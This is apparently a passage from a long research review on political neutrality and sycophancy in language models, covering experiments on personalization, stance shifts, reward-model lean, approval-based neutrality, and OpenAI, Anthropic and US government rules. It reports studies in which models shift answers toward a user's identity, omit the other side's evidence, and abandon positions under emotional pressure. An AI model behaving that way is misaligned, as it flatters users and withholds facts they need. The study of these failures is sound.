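| Wang and colleagues | A user profile | The question alone | Up to 4.3% lower |
| Kelley and Riedl | A wrong opinion | The question alone | 14 to 15 points lower |
| Kelley and Riedl | A description of the user | A wrong opinion alone | About 1 further point lower |

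The last row is consistent with the first two. Kelley and Riedl always paired the description with the wrong opinion, so they measured only what a description adds once the user has already pushed the model towards an error. A description alone might do more harm. They also drew each personality trait at random, and few people would expect extraversion to predict someone's view of criminal procedure. A description that does suggest a view, such as political party membership when the question is about immigration and crime, could have a larger effect.

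A separate experiment by the same researchers included a control that helps identify the cause. Models defended a position in a debate, and the user replied, "I strongly disagree with your argument." For one model, Qwen3 235B, the researchers added different kinds of text to the prompt and had a judge compare each reply with one written without the addition. If the added text had no effect, the judge should pick the reply written with it as the more open and less confident one half the time. The judge did so exactly 50 percent of the time when the text was a description of Washington, DC, about as long as a user profile, and 83.5 percent of the time when it gave only the user's age, gender, education, work and income. This suggests that information about the user, rather than added text in general, made the model less assertive. It does not show that the model gave up any facts, since the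 model may have made the same claims in a less assertive tone.

Personalization does not always make models more accommodating. When people asked for personal advice, models given a description of the user were more sympathetic and tentative but usually less willing to accept the user's framing of the problem. The judge picked the personalized answer as more accepting only 26.8 percent of the time. When users asked whether they had been at fault in a quarrel, the description had no consistent effect on how much the models blamed them. Kelley and Riedl suggest that personal details strengthen whatever role a model has taken on, making an adviser more probing and a debating partner more agreeable.

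### Separating who users are from what they think

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separately tested whether models lean toward a user because of her identity (for example, conservative Christian) and because of her opinion (for example, a complaint about a new regulation). They wrote 450 short news items on American policy disputes, each with evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air quality rules raise investment in new renewable energy projects by 22 percent and manufacturers' spending on compliance by 12 percent. Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a description of one of nine American political groups, with a first-person opinion that gave no clue to the writer's identity, and with both the description and the opinion.

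A panel of three language models, two of which were among the 13 being tested, rated the political stance of every comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). All 13 models' comments shifted towards the views the models associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The gap between a model's largest shifts to the right and to the left was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the user stated an opinion but no identity, the order reversed. Llama's comments on right-leaning and left-leaning opinions were 10.3 points apart, while Kimi's shifted away from the user's opinion. Across the models, susceptibility to identity and susceptibility to stated opinions had a correlation of −0.76, so a test that uses only stated opinions could rate a model as steady when it is highly responsive to identity labels.

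Combining the two signals moved the models by less than the sum of their separate effects. This may help explain why the extra description added so little in Kelley and Riedl's test, where the user had already stated an opinion. When the signals conflicted, some models followed the label and ignored what the user had just said. When a user from a group called Committed Conservatives argued for a left-leaning policy, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right. The judges agreed less in this condition, so the exact figure is uncertain.

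A change of stance may be acceptable here, since the prompt asked for an opinion and the proposal lets advice vary with a user's priorities. But in the identity condition, the model had to guess those priorities from the user's group, and the guess could be wrong. A conservative may care more about clean air than most conservatives do, just as a resident of a neighbourhood full of group B voters may belong to group A.

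Fu and colleagues also assigned political identities to five of the models themselves. The assigned identity explained between 11 and 25 percent of the variation in the models' stances, but at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far a user shifted those stances. Telling a model to speak as a centrist therefore changes its initial stance but does little to keep users from shifting it.

Stance scores can't be used to tell whether a model's view of the facts has changed. To test this, researchers could use the same four conditions for the speed limit and ask the model separately for an injury estimate and a recommendation. Each user would prioritize either safety or travel time, and would believe that the limit prevents either 2 or 4 serious injuries. All four should get the same injury estimate. If the estimate differed between users with the same priority, it would show that the user's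 belief had affected the estimate, and if it differed between users with the same belief, it would show that the user's values had.

### Training for truth and political leaning

Training a model on facts could also affect its value leanings. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first tested three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. Since ordinary preferences reflect many things, the researchers then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones.

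They used four datasets. The first contains claims based on Wikipedia about people, places and other subjects, the second contains school-level science questions, and the third contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. The fourth contains simple true and false statements written by language models. They trained Pythia-based reward models of three sizes on each dataset and repeated every run with five different splits of the data.

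To test the reward models for political leaning, researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write TwinViews, 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic and in a similar style. One pair sets the claim that investing in clean energy will create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future against the claim that subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. The reward models had not trained on these statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of training dataset and model size, they gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size.

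The researchers removed political content from the truthfulness data before training the models, so that content cannot explain the leaning. They found it by searching for political keywords and reading the matches. It made up about 2 percent of the questions on misconceptions and less than 1 percent of the other datasets, including 35 science questions about climate change.

They next checked whether simple word patterns could explain the reward models' political lean. If both false statements in the training data and right-leaning statements often contained "not", a model might give both lower scores. They trained a basic classifier that counts single words and sequences of two or three words, then applied it to the political pairs. For the statements written by language models, the classifier leaned in a similar way to the reward models, so style may well explain that result. For the other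 three datasets, the classifier's lean had no clear relationship to that of the reward models.

The leaning also varied by topic. The researchers calculated each topic's gap by adding a topic-specific adjustment to the overall gap between left and right. Left-leaning statements scored about 0.23 higher on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored about 0.15 higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxes. These differences are small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.23 means a 56 percent chance of preferring the left-leaning statement, where 50 percent would be neutral.

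### Other explanations for the leaning

Many TwinViews statements contain factual claims. For example, whether clean energy investment creates jobs is a factual question, and a reward model that has learned to recognize true statements should favour the side with better evidence. Other pairs are almost purely evaluative, such as one about whether a woman should have the right to choose an abortion. TwinViews labels pairs by topic but not by whether they make factual claims, so the average gap combines both kinds of pair.

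Factual accuracy is probably not the whole explanation, though. If it were, one would expect the largest gap on climate change, where scientific findings bear directly on the political argument. But the models trained on truthfulness data had a gap of only about 0.07 on that topic, much smaller than their gap on labour unions. Ordinary reward models, by contrast, favoured the left more on climate change than on any other topic in the analysis.

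The left-leaning and right-leaning statements could also differ in style, because GPT-3.5 wrote both halves of every pair and may be better at sounding like one side than the other. The researchers had a small model, Gemma 2B, classify the statements. It gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 81 percent of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 65 percent of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements expressed conservative ideas in language more typical of the left. The word-counting control would miss differences in tone or structure spanning more than three words.

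A third possibility is that the association came from Pythia's pretraining, before the reward models were trained. Certain political positions may appear more often alongside careful, factual writing in the pretraining text. A model that learns to reward text resembling an encyclopedia might then favour those positions too. Larger models pick up more such associations, which would fit the effect of size. Fulay and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining may influence the results on highly politicized topics.

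The experiment by Fulay and colleagues shows that a score intended to measure only truth can also be politically biased, even when nobody put that bias in the data on purpose. It does not show that the truth favours the left, or that an accurate model must adopt left-wing values, because they leave open whether training for truth produces more political bias than training for other objectives. Training the same Pythia models on pairs with randomly assigned labels, or on another distinction such as formal against informal writing, could help separate the effect of truth from the effect of training in general. If those models also leaned left, learning about truth would not be the cause.

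This matters for designs like Shen and colleagues', which combine separate scores for separate objectives. A developer who adds an accuracy score would want it to be neutral about how to trade off values. She could check this with pairs of statements that agree on every fact, such as "preventing 2 serious injuries is worth 300,000 hours of travel" and "preventing 2 serious injuries is not worth 300,000 hours of travel". If the accuracy score is consistently higher for one side across many such pairs, with the wording balanced, raising the weight on accuracy will also change the model's political leanings.

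### Omissions and longer conversations

Most of these accuracy tests require a model to choose one option or give one short answer, so they are easy to score but can't show whether it would leave out one side's evidence in a longer response. Fu and colleagues' judges checked for such omissions in models' comments on the news. When the models had no information about the user, 9 percent of comments gave one side's facts or arguments and omitted the other's. The share rose to 20 percent when the models were given the user's political group, 28 percent when they were given the user's opinion and 39 percent when they were given both.

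A comment on the air quality rules might tell a conservative reader about the 12 percent rise in compliance spending but omit the 22 percent increase in investment, without saying anything false. Every condition used the same news item, so the growing number of omissions must come from the information about the user. The exact rates are less certain because language models did the judging. In a check of 100 responses, their ratings of political stance correlated with human ratings at 0.63.

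PRISK found something similar in practical advice. Wang and colleagues asked 100 open questions on behalf of 50 imaginary people, pooled the options that the models suggested, and marked which ones would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4 percent of the options useful to the user when it had no profile, and 34.2 percent when it had one. People often want a shorter list, and the model may have left out good options to make room for better ones. But what it omitted also varied with attributes such as gender and age, so two people who could both have used an option were not equally likely to hear about it.

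Asking a model to consider first whether it needs the user's information reduced irrelevant references to that information much more than it reduced the omission of useful options. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had a profile and retrieved conversations, its score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91 out of 100, but the proportion of useful options it mentioned rose only from 30.6 to 38.9 percent. A user who no longer sees her age and job in every answer might reasonably conclude that the model has stopped tailoring its answers to her, even though most of the tailoring remains.

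Experiments that ask single questions also don't test whether a model holds its position under repeated argument. Kelley and Riedl had one copy of Qwen3 235B defend a position for ten rounds while another copy argued against it. The defender became more likely to switch sides as the rounds went on. Giving it a description of its opponent did not significantly change this. But when the opponent based its arguments on invented personal experiences, relationships and feelings, the defender switched significantly more often, even though the arguments were not longer than before.

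Changing sides is not always a mistake. The researchers had assigned the defender a position that may have been wrong and told it to reconsider if the other side's arguments were compelling. Their count of reversals does not separate cases where the model heard a good reason from cases where it gave in. One debate was about whether biofuel is a sustainable way to cut carbon emissions. A farmer's account of losing his income is evidence of what a policy would cost him, and a model might properly give that cost more weight in its advice, but it is not evidence of how much carbon biofuel emits.

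## What people on opposing sides accept as a fair answer

Readers may reject a model's answer if they think it favours their opponents, even when the model gives both sides the same accurate facts. Several research teams have therefore asked people on opposing sides to rate models' political answers. The ratings show which answers people accept, and one proposed standard of neutrality uses only such ratings.

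### Balanced approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a model asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. In his version, people judge whether the answer represents their view fairly among others, not whether it is the answer they wanted.

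*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the definition exact. Its method first discards any answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. From the remaining answers, which form the Pareto frontier, it chooses the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, between the two sides' approval scores. If one answer scores 0.5 on both sides and another scores 0.65 on both, the method discards the first, even though it is perfectly balanced. For the same reason, a refusal that annoys both sides equally is not neutral if another answer would get more approval from both.

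Stray rejected objectivity as a standard, partly because an answer can mislead by what it leaves out even if every statement is true. He also doubts that people could usefully rate answers for objectivity, because the idea is not coherent enough. Approval can catch some omissions that a test of accuracy would miss. If a model left the quieter streets out of its answer about the speed limit, members of group C would probably object, but only if they already knew about the noise.

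He also rejects a model that never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train one by penalizing every shift in users' voting intentions, but the model would learn to withhold the facts most likely to persuade them. Maximum equal approval allows persuasion as long as both sides consider the argument fair.

His moral reason is that people deserve equal respect even when their opinions don't. Stray and colleagues add a practical reason: a single source everyone trusts is better than rival sources for groups hostile to each other. Fisher and colleagues argue that even evaluating political neutrality is often impossible in theory. Defining neutrality by survey results avoids that difficulty, but the results depend on who the raters are and what they know.

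### How the researchers tested it

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, carbon taxes and the minimum wage. For each issue, they used answers to a standard survey question to sort people into two sides. They sorted people issue by issue because many don't fit one political camp. Most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers to the four questions they received.

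The prompts came from Reddit and were lightly edited. Each issue had ten prompts, ranging from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. One neutral prompt is a request for opinions on gun control, and one charged prompt is the question of how raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour benefits anyone.

Every prompt received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an argument for the policy, an argument against it and a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side a paragraph of the same length and ended with the trade-offs, without taking a side.

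The 7,434 participants each read four answers, one per issue, without knowing which model had written them. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale, which produced the 208,152 ratings in the PARETO dataset. Five statements described the answer, such as whether it was fair or included the reader's view, and two were about trusting and using the model. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement was scored as 0, a neutral reply as 0.5 and strong agreement as 1.

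A score of 0.7 could mean that nearly everyone agreed mildly, or that 70 percent agreed strongly and 30 percent disagreed strongly, so it does not show what share of people approved. Each of the 1,600 answers had only about 19 readers, roughly nine per side. The study can therefore compare kinds of answer, averaged over many prompts, but it provides little evidence about any single answer.

### Which answers won approval

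The table gives average approval over the 20 issues. The last column shows how often each kind of answer came closer to maximum equal approval than the others tested.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
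| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The balanced format did best, and every model's default answers except Grok's pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's averages for the two sides were nearly equal, but its lean varied widely by issue, from liberal on abortion to conservative on deportation. Its default answer was on the Pareto frontier for only 5 percent of issues, because other answers usually pleased both sides more. The study used only GPT-5.4 to write balanced answers, so it doesn't show which company's model is best at writing them.

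On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, but high scores from both sides were harder to get on abortion and healthcare. Approval of the models' answers was also lower when the prompt was politically or emotionally charged.

On each side, approval was about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for an argument for the reader's own side. The drop was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent, and on moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14 percent. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

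Fairness ratings, by contrast, were about the same for a one-sided argument that readers agreed with and an answer that presented both views. On average, agreement that the answer was fair was no more than 2 percent lower for the balanced answer. A reader's fairness rating is therefore weak evidence of balance when the answer supports her position, and the other side's ratings are needed to detect one-sidedness.

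### Whether factual questions were kept apart

*Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), an earlier project plan, proposed testing three types of question: value questions with no empirical answer, factual questions with high consensus, and policy questions that mix the two. The published study includes only policy questions, which Stray and colleagues describe as driven by values. For example, they asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. The study therefore can't compare results across the three types, and Stray and colleagues leave disputes about facts to future work.

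The answers still contain factual disputes. Whether a $15 minimum wage would cost jobs is a factual question, and someone's view of the policy may depend on it. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to state its one-sided arguments "directly as facts" instead of attributing them to supporters, and then had it shorten the same arguments for the balanced answer. The two middle paragraphs could therefore make incompatible factual claims. A reader would learn what each side says but not who is right, and the study did not measure whether the claims were accurate.

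Participants' comments hint at how much accuracy influenced them. Stray and colleagues had a model sort the comments by the reasons people gave. Participants praised factual accuracy in 26 percent of comments on the one-sided arguments they liked and 13 percent of comments on the balanced answers they liked. They complained of factual errors in only 4 to 6 percent of comments on answers they disliked. Few people would check a claim during a survey of about ten minutes, and a confident argument for their own side may sound more accurate to them.

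### A false answer that both sides like

An invented case shows why approval cannot serve as a test of truth. Suppose a city tries the lower speed limit for a year. Serious injuries fall on the road and do not rise anywhere else, although opponents had predicted that traffic would move to side streets and cause just as many injuries there. One false answer is that both sides were right, because injuries fell on the road but rose on the side streets. This flatters everyone, and 70 percent of each side approve. The true answer is that the predicted rise never happened, and 80 percent of supporters but 40 percent of opponents approve of it.

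Neither answer scores higher with both sides, so both are on the frontier. The false answer has a gap of zero and the true one a gap of 40 points, so the rule selects the false one. Stray and colleagues also consider choosing by the ratio of the scores or by the lower score, and both methods select the false answer. It would still be selected even if every supporter and 69 percent of opponents approved of the true answer.

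Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval does not make an answer true, but they expect their rule to push models towards accuracy because people object to misleading arguments from the other side. They cite research suggesting that political motives help crowds check facts. By this reasoning, supporters in the invented case who had seen the city's figures would object to the imaginary injuries, and the false answer would lose its 70 percent approval.

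This safeguard works only if someone knows the truth and has a reason to defend it. It would fail if supporters had never seen the figures, or if a false claim suited both sides, such as the claim that the trial had cost taxpayers nothing. Stray and colleagues treat the effect on accuracy as an open empirical question.

A developer could avoid the problem by excluding false answers first and using approval only to choose among true ones. Suppose another true answer reports the same finding about injuries but also mentions the 300,000 hours that drivers lost, and 75 percent of supporters and 60 percent of opponents approve of it. The rule would now select this answer, because the gap in approval between the two sides is 15 points instead of 40. Opponents would learn that they had been wrong about the side streets from an answer that also acknowledged the time they really had lost.

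Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which sides to represent by how many people hold a position, not how plausible it is. If an answer has room for four sides, it would represent any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. Like using a poll to decide which answers are reasonable, this rule would let in common factual errors, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds.

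Stray thinks a model should give the best arguments for a flat earth to a user who believes in one, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth prove more convincing. This is compatible with shared facts as long as the model tells every user who asks that the earth is round, and the approval of flat-earthers doesn't determine how firmly it says so.

### Perceived slant

Other researchers asked people which way answers leaned, not whether they approved of them. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans judged the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Participants compared anonymized answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

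Respondents perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but the finding is harder to dismiss because Democrats saw one too. People with strong views tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media effect. This could explain the Republicans' ratings, but not why Democrats thought the answers favoured their own side.

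The ranking of companies is less certain. In the original study, people saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, followed by those of xAI, which makes Grok. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later run in which Grok was the most left-leaning, whereas Stray and colleagues found that its default answers had almost no overall lean. The teams used different questions, measures and versions of the models.

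Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance, and people found the resulting answers less biased and better. Hall adds in an essay that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they didn't perceive as slanted. That correlation is ambiguous, since someone who likes an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted. The effect of the neutral instruction is better evidence, because the researchers changed how the models answered.

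A slant rating doesn't show what a reader objected to. When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition because executions leave no second chance. People saw this answer as left-leaning. According to Harrison, it did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Either omission could have made the answer seem slanted to a reader, but how much the families' wishes should count is a question of values, while deterrence is a question of fact.

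When an answer is purely factual, perceived slant may mostly reflect what readers already believe. Suppose the speed limit prevents 2 serious injuries a year. Opponents accept that figure, but supporters believe the limit prevents 4. The true figure will look neutral to opponents and slanted against the limit to supporters, so if researchers average the two groups' ratings, the answer will seem to lean against the limit. A false answer of 3 would look too low to supporters and too high to opponents, and its average rating could be exactly neutral.

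Hall accepts that users can see a false answer as neutral and a true one as slanted. He told Harrison that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as bias, and that the team planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. The study's 30 questions covered contentious issues without a clear right answer, so its results cannot show how often people mistake accuracy for slant.

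His essay also gives an example of excessive neutrality. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it answered that it was up to each individual to decide. Hall wants developers to test whether models can distinguish empirical claims from normative ones, and to document when a model states a conclusion and when it presents several views. Developers' own bias tests use models in place of human raters. Hall doubts that models can fill this role, because their judgments of slant often differ from people's.

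### Facts that look like opinions

People often have trouble telling factual statements from opinions. The Pew Research Center (2018), in *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, asked 5,035 American adults to classify statements as factual, meaning that evidence could prove or disprove them, or as opinions. Only 26 percent classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35 percent classified all five opinions correctly. Respondents who mistook a factual statement for an opinion tended to disagree with it. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-Opinion Differentiation*, gave people a longer list and found that nearly half did no better than chance.

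A reader who mistakes an accurate injury estimate for an opinion will expect the opposite opinion too, and may call the answer unfair without it. A model's answer could reduce this misunderstanding by including how the estimate was made and what evidence would change it.

It is hard to say how much political disagreement rests on different factual beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,414 Americans about six claims that conflict with the consensus among orthodox academic economists, such as that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. Ninety-three percent agreed at least moderately with one or more of the claims. But the researchers had chosen the claims because they are common misconceptions, and some are partly value judgments, such as the claim that the government should cut spending in hard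 times as a household must.

Correcting someone's false belief may not change her view on policy. A person who says immigration takes jobs, for example, may have opposed it first for other reasons. Surveys can also exaggerate how much people disagree about facts. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Some respondents had apparently been expressing loyalty to their party instead of reporting what they believed.

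### When people expect bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison then tested whether perceived bias makes people less willing to accept a correction. In their experiment, 2,144 people who held at least one of the six misconceptions discussed it with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The model had instructions to persuade them of the economists' consensus without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, one group read nothing about bias and another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also read true information about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

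Among people who read no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who read the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The share who completely abandoned the misconception was 34.4 percent without a warning and 22.1 percent with the strongest one. The general caution made no clear difference, and the effect of the partisan warnings did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

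People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the difference came from what people had read about it. This supports Stray's practical argument, since a model that people distrust will be worse at conveying even well-supported facts. The result doesn't give developers a reason to soften a true claim until both sides approve of it, because that would give up the correction they wanted people to trust.

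The experiment involved one model and one short conversation, and the model was trying to persuade. Someone who has just heard that a persuader favours the other party has some reason to demand better arguments, so the drop in persuasion is not entirely a failure of reasoning. A model that only reported the evidence might provoke less resistance, or it might change fewer minds in every group.

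## How AI companies and the US government draw the line

A developer can't poll people on opposing sides before every answer, so a model needs general rules about when to give one answer and when to give several. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such rules for their models, and since 2025 the US government has had its own for language models that federal agencies buy. All three sets of rules distinguish in some way between facts and contested opinions, but none fully explains how to treat a question that involves both.

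### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 27 October version separates questions of fact from questions of value roughly as the proposal to share facts would. If a user asks whether the earth is flat, the model should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. If the user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

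OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, and says a model should clearly state that genocide and slavery are wrong. It justifies this on openly moral grounds, which is a sensible way to handle value questions that a developer regards as settled.

In a less clear passage, OpenAI says the model should give each perspective on a topic attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but gives no formula for combining the two. They would conflict if, for example, many people believed that antibiotics cure colds, which no evidence supports. The same passage favours views that reliable sources support, which would probably exclude this one, but the model then has to judge which sources are reliable.

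The difficulty is easiest to see in OpenAI's example of a good answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The model replies that higher taxes can raise significant revenue for public services, and that some proponents also consider them fair. It reports that opponents expect less investment and slower growth, and adds that wealthy people may move their money abroad. It concludes that the decision involves balancing revenue, economic effects and values.

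This answer is polite to both sides, but most of the disagreements it presents as competing perspectives are factual, such as how much revenue a tax would raise and how much money would leave the country. Only the point about fairness is mainly about values. A reader learns that the two sides expect different things, but not how large either effect is likely to be or which expectation has better evidence. She could conclude that the size of capital flight is a matter of political preference.

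OpenAI also lets users ask for one side's case. For example, a model should write an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys if a user asks for one, even though its default answer would be balanced. This is steerable pluralism, and it is compatible with shared facts if the model selects considerations without inventing any.

The passage on sycophancy contains the rule closest to the proposal. For objective questions, the facts in a model's answer should not change with how a user phrases her question, and the model should not change its stance just to agree with her. If a supporter and an opponent of the tax both ask how much it would raise, they should get the same figure.

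However, a user can switch this protection off. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only explicit instructions can override. A user has to ask for "a different factual stance", so the change is visible and doesn't creep in from the tone of the conversation. That seems fine for a novelist who wants a character to be wrong, but it is riskier when one party gives the instruction and another reads the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company building a product on the model tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model then presents that view to users as its own. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The rules are stricter in ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. Third parties may not introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed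 opinions, and personalization may not override the rules on truth and objectivity.

The Spec has changed since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the newest version dates from 18 August 2026 and clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which can appear in questions such as "Since the tax raised nothing last time, why try it again?" The notes list no change to the rules on objectivity, though they also mention small edits without describing them.

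OpenAI ultimately decides what its models should treat as settled. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the Spec, and adopted some changes where they did not. But the Spec names only a handful of settled questions, so the trained model has to classify the rest as they come up in each conversation.

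### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new version of its equivalent document, the constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026. The constitution relies more on the model's judgment and less on detailed rules. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should report it plainly, even when people don't want to hear it.

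Anthropic's post on even-handedness, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), gives a shorter rule, which is that Claude should represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Because the rule puts both kinds of consensus in one phrase, it is easy to remember but hard to apply.

In the speed-limit example, there is empirical consensus on the estimates but no moral consensus, so the rule calls for multiple perspectives. That is right for the recommendation but wrong for the number of injuries, and the phrase alone gives a model no instruction to treat them differently. In the opposite case, everyone agrees that poisoning children is bad, but toxicologists disagree about whether a low dose of a chemical would do it. A parent then needs a range of estimates and the reasons for it, rather than a range of moral outlooks.

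The two kinds of consensus also involve different people. Toxicologists' agreement carries special weight when it is about a chemical but not when it is about slavery, and the phrase doesn't specify whose consensus a model should look for. The constitution's distinction between differing values and ambiguous evidence is a better guide, because applying it at least requires identifying why people disagree.

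Anthropic, like OpenAI, writes the rule and lets the model decide most individual cases. Neither company publishes a list of the factual questions its models treat as settled, so an outsider has to find out by asking the models.

### What federal agencies may buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It sets two requirements for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily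 find out about them.

The government's case for the order begins with real failures. An image generator had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. Another model had answered that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private products but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. That is a reasonable position for a customer, and agencies need models that describe the past correctly. OpenAI's Spec includes a version of the nuclear example, in which the only acceptable answer is that misgendering one person to stop a war would be okay.

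Testing truth and neutrality separately also improves on a single test of consensus, because an agency can ask whether a model got a fact wrong without first deciding whether the error was political. The condition about what users can find out deals with a problem that OpenAI's rules don't address. A vendor that secretly instructed an agency's model to oppose affirmative action would seem to violate the order, whereas OpenAI generally allows companies to customize a model's viewpoint without telling users.

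The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and it counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. Critics object that this classes contested matters as ideology in advance, and they are right about some of these matters. Researchers can test whether employers respond less often to certain names by sending out identical job applications under different names, so that is a factual question, while what an employer should do about a difference is a question of values. If an agency treated any finding of unconscious bias as ideological, its neutrality requirement would rule out an answer that its truth-seeking requirement requires.

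Defenders can reply that the order forbids manipulating answers to favour a dogma, not reporting evidence. Some uses of "systemic racism" do combine a claim about causes with a judgment about blame, like the thick terms that philosophers discuss. The reply would be stronger if the order said its list covers only the judgments. Because it does not, a cautious vendor may find it safer to avoid the subject. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* grants that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, sometimes by design, but warns that pressure to tilt them towards conservatives to please the administration would also undermine trust.

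In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was unclear how companies could comply. The White House budget office answered that December in memorandum M-26-04, mostly by requiring documents. At a minimum, a vendor must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model such as a model card, guidance for users and a way for them to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that need more can ask how the vendor trained the model, what standing instructions it receives and how it performed on bias tests. Vendors generally don't have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

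The memorandum gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, circulated a draft contract clause on AI that incorporated the two principles. The President decided that DEI is a dogma, but individual agencies judge whether a particular answer breaks the rules. They have considerable leverage because the order directs them to write contracts under which they can make a noncompliant vendor pay for removing its model.

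### One question under all the rules

Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise by a certain amount. In this invented case, 1 million workers would get a raise, and credible studies estimate that between 10,000 and 100,000 people would lose their jobs. One voter would accept a lost job if at least 5 other workers get a raise, while another would require at least 40.

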